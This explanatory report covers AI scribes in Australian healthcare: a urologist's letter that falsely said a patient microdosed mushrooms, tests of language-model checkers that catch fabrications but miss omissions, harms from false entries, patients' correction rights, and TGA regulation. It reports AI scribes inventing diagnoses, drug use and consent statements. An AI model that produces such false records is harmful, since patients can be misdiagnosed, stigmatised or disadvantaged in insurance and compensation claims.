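Green knew immediately that the statement was false, without a transcript or a recording. Patients are the best available people to check facts about their own lives, such as what drugs they take and which breast had the cancer. If the clinic had shown her the letter before sending it, the error would probably never have reached her family doctor.

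Patients are less able to check a diagnosis, an examination finding or the dose of an unfamiliar drug. Some can't read the letter easily or won't have time, and an urgent referral shouldn't wait for a reply. A patient may also want to remove something true, such as heavy drinking, so the doctor would still have to decide whether to keep it. A clinic could reduce these problems by asking patients to confirm only a short list of their medicines, allergies, habits and history.

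Many developers use a language model to compare a note with its transcript and flag problems. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested how well this works. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound version and one with a single deliberate error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202.

Researchers first tested whether eight versions of an AI checker would score a flawed note lower than a correct version of the same note. Guessing would get half the pairs right. The checkers got 79% to 94% right when the flawed note had an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% when it had an omission. Omissions are harder to catch because the note contains no false statement to compare with the transcript.

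A clinic has no error-free version of a note to compare it with, so the more practical measure is how often a checker flags a note on its own. The simplest version of the checker flagged 84.0% of notes with an added or altered statement and 8.9% of sound notes, which makes it very useful for catching fabrications like the one in Green's letter. For omissions, the best of the versions that gave a score flagged 8.3% of flawed notes and 6.5% of sound ones, which is barely better than flagging notes at random.

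The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version did this in a single request and cost less than five cents per note. It found 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones. Another version checked each fact separately and cost 45 cents per note. It found only 24.6% of notes with an omission, but wrongly flagged just 2.7% of sound ones. It also named the missing fact, such as an allergy, so the doctor could look for it without rereading everything. This version was weak at detecting fabrications because an invented sentence doesn't remove any of the listed facts, so a clinic would need another checker alongside it.

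These settings did not work well on notes from commercial scribes. On 261 such notes, the single-request version flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which the earlier test had found no error. Some of the flags in the second group may have been correct, because the earlier test was strict about what it counted. With a threshold reset for these notes, the two rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. A buyer therefore can't judge much from a vendor's claim about its checker without the false-alarm rate on notes like their own.

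Buyers should also ask what the checker looks for. Composo, which employs Fox and colleagues, uses a checker in production that is instructed not to count omissions as errors. When the researchers deleted this instruction, the checker did no better. When they instructed it to report important omissions, it flagged 25.6% of the notes that had one, but it still wrongly flagged 12.1% of sound notes.

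An AI checker also relies on the transcript, including any mistakes in it. If speech recognition had turned a drug's name into "mushrooms", the false statement in Green's letter would have matched the transcript and probably passed. If the error came from later dictation, the checker could have caught it only if the clinic had kept the transcript of the visit and run the checker on the final letter.

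## What can a false entry cost a patient, and how is it corrected?

Rebecca Green feared that a mention of illegal drugs would harm her compensation claim for a workplace injury, but no published account reports that it did. False entries can also point a doctor towards the wrong illness or treatment, and patients have described this happening. In Australia, a patient can have a false entry corrected free of charge, but the clinic has to alert others who received it only if the patient asks.

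### Effects on diagnosis and treatment

A family doctor who believed that mushrooms explained Green's bleeding would have less reason to look for the real cause. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means settling on an early piece of information and adjusting too little after learning more. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, researchers have documented it in medicine, including when the early information is another clinician's first impression. A specialist's letter probably influences a doctor at least as much as a first impression does. For Green this is only a risk, since nobody has reported what her family doctor made of the letter.

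Other patients say that mistakes in their records did affect their treatment. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed American patients in 2017, before AI scribes were widely used. One patient was referred for physical therapy on the wrong body part, which led to two more visits and a significant delay. Another found that a doctor was relying on a note with a tenfold error in an infusion dose. The researchers did not check these accounts against the records.

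Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that a patient in London was invited to a diabetic screening because an AI-generated record falsely said the patient had diabetes. The record also mentioned suspected heart disease and gave a fake hospital address. The software was Annie, a summarising tool from Anima Health, rather than a scribe. Health service officials called the incident a one-off human error, but that doesn't rule out a fabrication by the software that a person failed to catch.

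A false entry can change prescribing too. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reports physicians' complaints about invented diagnoses, examination findings and medicines, and about incorrect immunisation records. These complaints were about errors in documents, not wrong prescriptions. A doctor who thought Green took psychedelics might have hesitated to prescribe an antidepressant or a strong painkiller, but no account mentions this happening.

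### Stigma

A mention of drugs can also change how staff see a patient. *When Words Shape Care*, a teaching guide for medical schools, summarises two studies. In one, medical students and junior doctors read notes about a patient with sickle cell disease, a painful blood disorder. Those whose notes called the patient a "sickler" were less likely to recommend opioid painkillers and more likely to report a negative impression. In the other, mental health professionals more often judged people's character and recommended punitive measures when the people were described as "substance abusers" rather than as having substance use disorders.

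The effect is harder to find in hospital data. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* examined 221 hospital encounters. Stigmatising wording made no measurable difference to costs, 30-day readmissions, or how many patients started medication for addiction or left against medical advice. But the hospital had a strong addiction service, and a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

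This research compares kinder and harsher words for a condition the patient really has. Green's letter attributed drug use to someone who says she had never tried the drug, which could matter more than word choice. In a similar case from Bell and colleagues' survey, a patient had been sober for six years, but the record said "I drink socially", and new doctors believed it.

### Compensation, insurance and work

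The false entry could plausibly harm Green's claim. An insurer assessing an injury may ask for medical records, and a mention of illegal drugs could give it a reason to question the cause of a symptom or the claimant's honesty. The dispute could delay payments even if the claimant wins. The urologist's apology and corrected letter would be valuable evidence if anyone raised the matter.

Gefen reports that Green thought unnoticed errors could also affect other patients' jobs or insurance. Digital Rights Watch lists effects on insurance as a potential harm of a persistent error, not a documented one. The risk to employment is probably greatest in jobs with medical checks, such as driving a train. An employer would normally have no reason to see a urologist's letter, but a doctor filling in a fitness-for-work form might rely on it.

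### How an error spreads

When the urologist sends the letter to the family doctor, any mistake in it is then in both doctors' records. If the family doctor adds "uses psychedelic mushrooms" to the patient's history, the software may include it in the next referral. A physiotherapist, a pain specialist and an insurer could all receive the statement without seeing the original letter. It might then look more reliable because it would appear in several records.

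Doctors also copy and paste text themselves. A doctor quoted in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives*, a study of hospital record systems, said that staff cut and paste, "which means often wrong information is perpetuated". In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) found that the share of copied text in notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) at an American intensive care unit rose from 42% to 56% between 2017 and 2022.

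One reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 of the residents' notes with test results, drug records and orders. Every note contained copied text, and 46% contained text from another author. The reviewer found 521 errors in the copied passages, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

Of the errors, 61% were omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan; 28% were statements that contradicted the records; and 11% were statements that had once been true but were out of date. The 86% figure therefore doesn't measure how many notes repeated a false statement. Intensive care patients' conditions also change from day to day, so old text in their notes becomes inaccurate faster than in a family doctor's files. The study is good evidence that copying lets errors survive, but it can't show how often a false sentence is copied from a specialist's letter into other records.

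An AI scribe that draws on the patient's chart can also repeat an old error in different words, so a search for the original sentence would miss it.

Correcting the urologist's own file doesn't change the family doctor's copy. If she sends a new letter, the family doctor may end up with both versions on file, and a busy reader could open either. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Green's family doctor removed or marked the first letter.

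### How often patients find mistakes

Bell and colleagues' survey provides a baseline for errors in patients' notes from before AI scribes. They invited 136,815 patients of three American health systems, and 21.7% responded. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about errors, 21.1% said they had found a mistake. Of those, 42.3% considered it serious, which is about 9% of the 22,889.

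These figures can't be compared with the error rates for AI scribes, because patients reported whether they had ever found a mistake in any of their notes. Some may have counted a disagreement with the doctor as a mistake, and others will have missed real errors.

Among patients who had read a single note, 9.9% reported a mistake, compared with 27.0% of those who had read four or more. The share also rose with education, from 12.0% of readers with a high school education or less to 25.6% of those with a master's degree or doctorate. Less educated patients probably overlook more errors or are less willing to call them mistakes, since doctors seem unlikely to make twice as many mistakes about highly educated patients. If so, relying on patients to catch errors protects some people better than others.

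In surveys elsewhere, the share of patients who had noticed errors in their records varies widely. *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* reports that 17.8% of 445 users of an online health record had noticed errors, some of them in letters. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* reports a figure of 47.9% among mental health patients in four northern European countries.

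In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a national survey in Sweden, about 42% of patients who had found an error or omission in their records said they did nothing about it.

### Correcting a record in Australia

Australia's Privacy Act gives patients rights of access and correction under Australian Privacy Principles 12 and 13. Patients usually start by asking for a copy of the record, which the provider can sometimes refuse. Avant's *Privacy Commissioner rules on psychiatrist’s refusal to provide patient access* describes a psychiatrist who could lawfully withhold records because releasing them might lead to self-harm, although the patient's GP thought harm extremely unlikely. A letter about kidney stones would rarely raise that concern.

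According to OAIC's *Correcting health information* (2019), a guide from the national privacy regulator, the practice must take reasonable steps to correct information that is inaccurate, out of date, incomplete, irrelevant or misleading for the purpose it is held for. This duty also applies if the practice finds the error itself. When a patient asks for a correction, the practice can suggest a form but can't insist on one, and it should normally respond within 30 days. It can't charge a fee.

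A medical opinion is not inaccurate just because the patient disagrees with it. With a letter like Green's, a practice might therefore defend the suggested cause of the bleeding as an opinion. The patient can answer that the opinion is misleading because it is based on a false claim.

A complete request would ask the practice to:

- correct the false statement and every conclusion based on it
- list everyone who received the letter
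- send each of them the correction and ask them to remove or clearly mark the old version
- confirm in writing what it has changed

Telling other recipients about the correction is the easiest step to miss. A practice must take reasonable steps to notify them only if the patient asks, and only if doing so is practicable and lawful. The guide says practices should tell patients they can ask for this. The duty covers recipients subject to the Privacy Act, including all private health providers and Australian government agencies. Notifying anyone else, such as a state public hospital, is good practice but not required under this duty. The practice also has to know where the letter went, which is one reason to keep detailed records of disclosures, as RACGP's *Use and disclosure of health information* advises.

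Writing to the family doctor as well is safer, because that practice holds its own copy and has a separate duty to correct it. The patient then doesn't have to rely on the specialist's message reaching the right file.

If a practice refuses to correct a record, it must explain why in writing, unless that would be unreasonable, and tell the patient how to complain. The patient can then ask it to attach a statement, usually no longer than a page, that they believe the information is wrong. Others who use the record should be able to see that statement. A patient who is unhappy with the practice's response can complain to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, according to its page *Correct your health information*.

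The law already requires practices to correct inaccurate records, so Digital Rights Watch is too pessimistic about correction when it warns that patients can't get inaccurate AI-generated records "corrected or removed". Its concern about removal is better supported, because deletion is only one of the steps a practice may take. In Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory, extra rules may require a practice to move harmful incorrect information to a separate, restricted record.

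Israel's rules are similar. The Patient's Rights Law of 1996 entitles patients to a copy of their medical record. The Privacy Protection Law of 1981 lets people ask an organisation to amend or delete incorrect information about them in its database. If the organisation agrees, it must also tell those who received the information from it, within limits set by regulation. A patient can challenge a refusal in court.

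### Before the visit and after the letter

An article from the University of Queensland (2025) suggests that patients ask whether the doctor will record or transcribe the visit, who will handle the data, and where it will be stored. Patients can also ask whether anyone will share the data or use it to train AI, and whether they can refuse and still receive the same care.

These questions are mostly about privacy, and good answers to them all would not have prevented Green's problem. A patient worried about accuracy should also ask whether the doctor will read each letter before it goes out, whether the patient can see it first, and how long the clinic keeps the transcript. Some doctors already show patients what the AI wrote. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes an American doctor who showed a patient the AI summary at the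 end of a 30-minute visit. The patient could also read the note at home.

Asking can be difficult. In a patient advocate's account on the digital health news site Pulse+IT, some patients, much like Green, didn't want to upset the doctor or use up the appointment, and others felt they couldn't say no. Digital Rights Watch describes a Melbourne psychiatrist who told new patients to find another service if they refused the scribe. It also describes a father who discovered during his son's appointment that a scribe was running. Nobody had asked for his consent, but he later received a note recording that he had given it. A patient who declines should therefore check that the record reflects this.

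When the letter arrives, Bell and colleagues' results offer a useful checklist. They sorted 356 descriptions of mistakes that patients considered very serious, and these were among the commonest types:

| Type of mistake | Share of descriptions | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 27.5% | Illnesses the patient never had, or a missing "not" |
| Medical history | 23.9% | Past illnesses, and whether the main complaint appears |
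| Medicines and allergies | 14.0% | Names, doses and missing allergies |
| Tests and procedures | 8.4% | Numbers, units and results |
| Physical examination | 6.7% | Examinations that never took place |
| Social history | 6.7% | Alcohol, smoking and drug use |
| Conversations | 6.7% | Advice or decisions that nobody discussed |
| Wrong patient | 6.5% | Age, sex and details from someone else's life |
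| Side of the body | 3.4% | Left and right |

Omissions are easier to spot if the patient writes down the main points of the visit before reading the letter.

A patient who finds an error should ask the clinic straight away to keep the transcript and the first draft. The audio has probably been deleted by then, but many scribe makers let clinics choose how long to keep the text, according to Digital Rights Watch.

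## Who is answerable for what an AI scribe writes?

An Australian doctor who signs a letter is responsible for its contents, whether a mistake came from software, a typist or the doctor. A company whose scribe invents facts may also bear some responsibility, as may a clinic that buys it and leaves its doctors too little time to check the drafts. Australian rules are clear about the doctor's duty but much less clear about the company's and the clinic's.

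### The clinician's duty

The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) works with national boards to register health professionals and handle complaints about them. One of its *Case studies* concerns a scribe that added a diagnosis to a patient's record. Ahpra holds that the practitioner remains responsible for the record whatever errors the technology makes, and must decide whether to accept a diagnosis the tool suggests. Arutz Sheva's article on Green's case included the same message from Ahpra.

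*Ahpra introduces AI guidance for health practitioners* (Gordon, Burrett and Etchegaray, 2024) explains that individual practitioners are responsible for all the AI they use in their practice, not only scribes. This applies to nurses, pharmacists and psychologists as well as doctors. The RACGP takes the same position, as does MDA National (2026), which tells its members that they must review, edit and approve every note.

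This makes things simpler for patients. Green doesn't have to find out whether a speech recogniser, a language model or a tired human put the false claim about mushrooms in her letter, because the urologist is answerable for the letter in any case.

A doctor can be responsible for a letter without having been careless with it. A patient who sues for negligence normally has to show that the doctor failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. No account reports that Green lost any compensation, so a claim for financial loss would probably be hard to win.

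Digital Rights Watch reports that insurers have told GPs they won't cover malpractice caused by a scribe's errors, but the interviews it quotes support a weaker claim. One GP, who admitted not having read the insurer's warning in detail, understood that a scribe's error would be "no defence" for a doctor who was sued. That doctor could still be covered, because malpractice insurance exists largely to pay for cases that doctors lose.

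### When a scribe counts as a medical device

The maker's duties depend mostly on the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia. A company can't supply a medical device there until the device is on a national register, unless an exemption applies. The TGA decides whether a scribe is a medical device based on its intended use.

The TGA considers a scribe that only transcribes and summarises a visit to be an administrative tool. Such a scribe can also draft a referral letter, as long as the letter communicates what the practitioner has already stated or documented. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis, treatment or test that the practitioner did not identify is a medical device. newsGP's *Little oversight officials air AI scribe worries* traces the exclusion for simpler software to reforms made in 2021.

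A maker can't avoid the rules just by describing its product modestly. The TGA also considers the design, the advertising and how a reasonable user would use the product. It does not accept a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the features suggest otherwise. It gives the example of two scribes with identical functions, one an administrative tool and the other a medical device because its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves patients' outcomes.

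The TGA gives five examples of scribes that are not devices, and in every one a health professional reviews the software's output. A scribe that saved its own notes and ordered tests without review would be a device. The exclusion therefore relies heavily on the doctor's review, and judging by the experiments with planted errors, doctors miss many mistakes.

### Which side of the line was Green's letter on?

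The statement that Green was microdosing mushrooms is patient history, even though it is false. The suggestion that this explained her bleeding is closer to a diagnosis, because it offers a cause for a symptom. Whether that suggestion would matter to the TGA depends on who first linked the mushrooms to the bleeding.

| Where the suggested cause came from | Likely position under the TGA's guidance |
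|---|---|
| The urologist mentioned a possible cause during the visit, and the scribe got the substance wrong | An administrative tool that made a mistake |
| The urologist dictated or typed the explanation herself | The explanation is hers, so it doesn't make the software a device |
| The scribe joined two separate facts by accident | Unclear |
| The scribe has a feature that suggests causes or diagnoses | A medical device |

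The third row is difficult because, taken literally, the guidance excludes only scribes that add no clinical content beyond what the health professional explicitly stated, so it would not exclude a scribe that made up a cause. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care also warns that a scribe that suggests a diagnosis nobody mentioned to the patient may have to be registered, even if its maker never intended it to do this.

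But the TGA seems to classify a scribe by what it is built and sold to do, so one accidental fabrication probably wouldn't make it a medical device. If it did, probably no scribe would qualify as an administrative tool, since all the products that researchers have tested closely make errors, yet the TGA has judged some popular scribes unlikely to be devices. A maker that knew its scribe regularly invented causes and did nothing about it would have a much weaker case for calling it an administrative tool.

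Oddly, a scribe that offers sensible diagnoses on request needs the regulator's attention, but one that only summarises may not, even if it does so badly. The claim that she used illegal drugs frightened Green most, yet it is the part of the letter least likely to bring the software under the TGA's rules.

Dictation software could also fall within the TGA's interest. TGA's *Digital Scribes*, a form for stakeholders in its recent review, defined a digital scribe as software that turns either clinical conversations or clinicians' dictation into text. The urologist was unsure which of these went wrong, but that would not have excluded her software from the review.

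### What the TGA found when it looked

The review followed the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Users had told the regulator that scribes often suggested diagnoses or treatments that the clinician had not identified. The TGA concluded that such products might be on sale illegally.

Digital Rights Watch found similar signs on vendors' websites. A page for Heidi, one of the scribes GPs use most, said the product could help by "suggesting possible diagnoses", but also told users that obtaining diagnoses beyond the content of the visit was against its policy. Heidi Health replied that the feature brings up information from the transcript to support the clinician's thinking, much like a search tool, and that technical guardrails prevent it from generating diagnoses. That is a reasonable answer if the guardrails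 work, but the warning to users would not be enough by itself under the TGA's guidance.

In early August 2026, Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, announced that the regulator was moving from talking to companies to taking action against them. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that Duffy described AI features that influenced clinicians' decisions and makers that failed to monitor their products after sale. She said some action could follow within 12 months.

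Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) gives the results, which the TGA had published by the end of October. The regulator identified about 100 suppliers and sent them a voluntary survey, which 40 answered. It then examined the 12 most widely used scribes:

- eight included functions likely to make them medical devices
- two needed more information
- two were unlikely to be devices

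Two-thirds of the most popular scribes have therefore probably crossed the line. The proportion could be quite different among the other 88 or so suppliers, because large companies have more money to add features.

A maker whose scribe is a device can apply to register it, stop selling it or remove the features that make it a device. Software that only makes recommendations to a health professional is exempt from registration, but its maker must still notify the TGA, meet the basic principles for safety and performance, and show users how the software arrived at each recommendation.

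Removing the features may well be the cheapest choice. It would protect patients from untested diagnostic advice but leave transcription and summarising unchanged. Mishearing a drug's name and inventing a patient's habits are both errors in those functions, so even successful enforcement could do little to prevent another letter like Green's.

### The clinic's duty

A clinic chooses the scribe, sets the length of appointments and decides whether letters can go out before anyone has read them. Neither the maker nor an employed doctor controls these things. HPCA asks practitioners whether they have considered how long reviewing a scribe's notes will take, and suggests they may need to change their schedules. A clinic that buys a scribe to fit in more patients but adds no time for checking makes errors more likely, whoever signs the notes.

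Privacy law also requires reasonable steps to keep patients' information accurate. According to Digital Rights Watch, the privacy regulator has noted that an AI system trained on data from other countries may not meet this requirement in an Australian clinic. NHS England, which runs England's health service, advises buyers to confirm that a scribe works well for people with different accents. Only the clinic knows its patients' accents and languages, so a vendor's general test can't replace this check.

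A clinic still has work to do after it buys the software. The TGA tells health professionals to reassess their tools regularly and check whether updates have added functions that change a scribe's legal status. That is a lot to expect of a small practice, since a vendor can change its product overnight.

Australian clinics have had little detailed help with these issues. Digital Rights Watch found that no trusted authority had published thorough advice on vetting the companies that make AI scribes, and released a *Guide for Using AI Scribes in the Medical Sector* (2026) with a list of questions to ask. NHS England's guidance is more practical and covers pilots, staff training, monitoring and liability.

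In a small private practice, the doctor may also run the clinic. Green's urologist promised to review how her clinic used AI, so she seems to have had at least some control over it. A junior doctor in a large hospital has the same duty to check every note but may have no say in which scribe the hospital buys or how many patients they have to see.

### Is there a regulatory vacuum?

Digital Rights Watch calls the Australian position a "regulatory vacuum". It mainly argues that doctors carry the legal risk for products whose accuracy no regulator has tested, while the companies disclose little about how the products work. It also says regulators have been slow to use their existing powers. When it published its report in July 2026, no AI scribe was on the national register of medical devices, although several vendors were advertising functions that seemed to require registration.

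The TGA lists several laws that apply to every scribe, including privacy law, consumer law and the states' laws on surveillance devices, and Ahpra can act against a careless doctor, so "vacuum" is too strong. But these laws mainly concern data, recording, sales claims and professional conduct. Digital Rights Watch is right that they don't require the maker of an ordinary scribe to show, before selling it, how often it writes something false.

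The group would prefer the TGA to treat every scribe as a medical device, even one that only transcribes or summarises. Vendors would have to show publicly that their products are safe, accurate and secure before selling them, and disclose their AI models and the results of tests on different accents. Clinicians would remain responsible for the final record, and medical practices would regularly audit their notes to track error rates. The group also wants a public body, such as Australia's AI Safety Institute, to test scribes and publish a list of approved ones.

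New Zealand already does something like the last of these. Digital Rights Watch reports that the country's public health service has endorsed four scribe providers. An endorsement helps a clinic choose, but its value depends on how carefully someone tested the products first.

The TGA has met some of these demands. It has published its review, and Duffy has promised enforcement. But it still treats a scribe that only summarises as an administrative tool. Duffy told the August conference that the existing law was fit for purpose and that the TGA did not plan new regulations. The TGA also told Digital Rights Watch in writing that its review would not assess how companies had trained and validated their AI models. The review looked at what the products are for, so it leaves open how accurate they are.

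The health department puts more weight on training. For scribes that are not medical devices, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-3154 departmental AI scribe use* (2026) names better skills and understanding among clinicians and patients as key ways to reduce the risk. Training would help doctors recognise typical errors, but it wouldn't show them which scribes make fewer.

The Australian Medical Association, which represents doctors, takes a position closer to that of Digital Rights Watch. It wants the TGA to regulate scribes because they support clinical decisions, and the law to state clearly what developers are liable for. Doctors have an interest in sharing the liability, but they have a fair point, since they can't inspect the software they answer for. According to Rheumatology Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, software vendors largely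 welcomed the review, provided that new guidance did not stifle innovation.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether patients can refuse an AI scribe. AusDoc's *Patients should have the right to refuse AI scribes ‘without retaliation’* reports that Digital Rights Watch wants patients to have a legal right to refuse AI "without retaliation". Ahpra has said that doctors can decline to see patients who won't agree to a scribe, according to Pursuit's *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes*. This matters for accuracy as well as privacy, because it is harder to argue that patients accepted the risk of a scribe's mistakes if they had little choice about its use.

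### England's rules are less strict than they look

Digital Rights Watch presents England as the better model. It reports that NHS England requires any scribe that summarises to have at least Class I status, the lowest-risk category of medical device, and a higher class if it produces diagnoses. The reasoning is that summarising is more than clerical work, because a summary always leaves something out and can introduce bias or fabrications. Information Age's *Patients deserve right to refuse AI scribes, watchdog warns* also reports that England already classifies such scribes as medical devices.

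Stanciuc describes a very different situation in England, where 27 scribes were in use in the health service on 31 August 2026 and none was regulated as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British counterpart of the TGA, published guidance that month but had not classified scribes as devices. There was also no England-wide oversight of the tools.

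The two accounts probably describe different bodies. NHS England can tell hospitals and GPs what to require from a supplier, but the MHRA regulates medical devices. A buyer's rule can require a scribe to have Class I status even if the regulator has not decided that scribes as a group are devices.

Even "none" may not be quite right. Digital Rights Watch cites a 2026 study by Claire Dady of 118 scribes available to British clinicians. Nine claimed Class I status, and Dady found six of those on the MHRA's register. Some of the six may not be among the 27 in use. More than 90% of the products did not claim Class I status, months after NHS England had told buyers to look for it.

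For most Class I devices, the maker declares that its own product meets the rules and then registers it, without the MHRA testing it first. NHS England's register of scribe suppliers also lists companies that have certified themselves. If Australia copied the English rule, each product would have a named company with legal duties, which is worth having, but the rule would not provide independent evidence of accuracy.

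### Lawsuits over consent

A patient is suing Sharp HealthCare, one of the largest health systems in southern California. He alleges that a clinician's device recorded his visit without his knowledge, and that the audio went to an outside company's servers and was used to produce a clinical note. He later found an entry on the patient portal stating that he had been told about the recording and had consented to it. He says both statements are false.

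Digital Rights Watch's July 2026 report calls the case a potential class action, meaning the patient hopes to sue on behalf of others too, and mentions no ruling. It also describes a separate federal case in California, in which patients are suing two health organisations over recordings they say they didn't know about. The claims in both cases are allegations.

If the Sharp patient is right, his record contains a fabricated statement about consent. This could happen if a template adds a standard sentence to every note, whether or not anyone has asked the patient. The clinic or vendor that wrote the template would then have caused the error, but only the clinician would have known whether the conversation about consent took place. An Australian father reported a similar entry after his son's appointment, so the problem may not be confined to one health system.

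The cases concern secret recording and privacy. A victory for the patients would push health organisations to ask for consent properly, but it would not decide who is liable when a scribe records the wrong drug.

### Should the doctor carry the responsibility alone?

There are good reasons to keep the doctor responsible. The doctor was in the room, knows what was said better than any regulator, and can correct a letter before sending it. If the law let doctors blame the software, some would check less carefully, and a patient with a false record could find the doctor and the vendor blaming each other.

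Tests before sale also have limits. Vendors often change the models inside their scribes, so a certificate might apply to a version no longer in use. A test can be too weak to matter, as in Ontario, where accuracy counted for about 4% of the marks. Small companies might not be able to afford a demanding test. Doctors might also trust an approved scribe more and read its drafts less closely.

None of this excuses the maker. Doctors answer for the drugs they prescribe, but drug companies must still run trials. The two duties differ because a doctor can fix one letter but can't make the speech recogniser more accurate on drug names, which the maker can do for every customer at once.

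The maker, or a central body, can also see patterns that a doctor can't. Suppose a scribe makes a particular dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 notes. A doctor who writes 100 notes a week would see it about once in two years, and would probably put it down to bad luck. Among 1,000 doctors using the same scribe, it would happen about ten times a week. If even a tenth of those cases were reported to a central register, the fault would show up within a month or two.

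Megan Prictor, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, sets out three options for Australia. The first is to keep the present exclusion, which Prictor notes leaves the obligations almost entirely with health professionals and patients. The second is an "exempt" class, in which makers would not have to register their scribes but would have to notify the TGA, meet its safety principles, show on request that they comply, and report adverse events. The third is to require full registration of every scribe as a medical device.

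The middle option looks the most sensible for ordinary scribes. The doctor would still be answerable for each letter, and the regulator would get a list of products and a record of what goes wrong, at a fairly low cost to small companies. The option would work better if makers also had to publish results from a common accuracy test and repeat the test after major updates, so that clinics could compare products.

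A reporting scheme would also need better records than many clinics keep, because an error report is much more useful if it includes the transcript and the first draft. Green's urologist, for example, could not have told the maker which part of the software, if any, had failed.

Prictor's middle option would require amending the medical device regulations, and Duffy has ruled out new regulations for now. But Duffy did acknowledge the missing information. When asked about making approval easier for AI products, Duffy said developers would first need a reliable way to learn about problems found in use.
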